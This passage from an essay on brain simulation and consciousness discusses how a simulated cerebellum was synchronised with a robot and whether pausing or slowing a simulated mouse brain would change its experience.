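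Naveros and colleagues had to match the speed of their simulation exactly to that of the robot, and they used the slowness of real nerves to do so. In the body, about 100 milliseconds pass between a sensation and the response to it. The robot's equipment took up only 15 of these, so the simulated cerebellum could work up to 85 milliseconds ahead and store its commands. A supervising program paused the simulation when it got too far ahead. When it fell behind, the program switched off learning first and then, if necessary, spikes. In a test with a simulated robot, the network ran normally about 70% of the time and was paused 29% of the time while the robot carried out stored commands. Learning or spikes were off only 1.3% of the time, with almost no effect on the result.

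If a simulated brain has experiences, we can ask whether these pauses affect them, a question that doesn't arise for living brains. Someone who thinks that experience depends on the order of the computations would say they don't, since the next state is the same however long the computer waits. On this view, a second of experience in Feldotto and colleagues' mouse would take 21 seconds in the laboratory but still seem like a second to the mouse.

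Godfrey-Smith gives some reason to doubt this. He holds that if the process behind an experience lasts a millisecond longer, the experience is different, even if the person can't tell. Taken literally, this would make the slowed mouse's experience 21 times longer. But he doesn't discuss slowing everything together, and his main examples concern relative timing, such as whether a neuron fires in time to join a particular group, which uniform slowing preserves. The mouse's behaviour couldn't show whether its experience had changed, because its memory and movements would have slowed by the same amount.

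The speed of a simulated brain matters much more if consciousness requires a physical body, because gravity and friction act in real time. The limit on running speed described earlier rules out the most detailed cortical models for now. A robot that can't fall over would partly avoid the problem. A slow brain could drive a wheeled robot one small step at a time and wait for the result, so it could still learn how its own movements change what it sees. But other things in the room would keep moving at normal speed. If the Allen Institute's mouse cortex, which runs 32 times slower than real time, controlled such a robot, a person walking past at 5 kilometres an hour would seem to be moving at 160.
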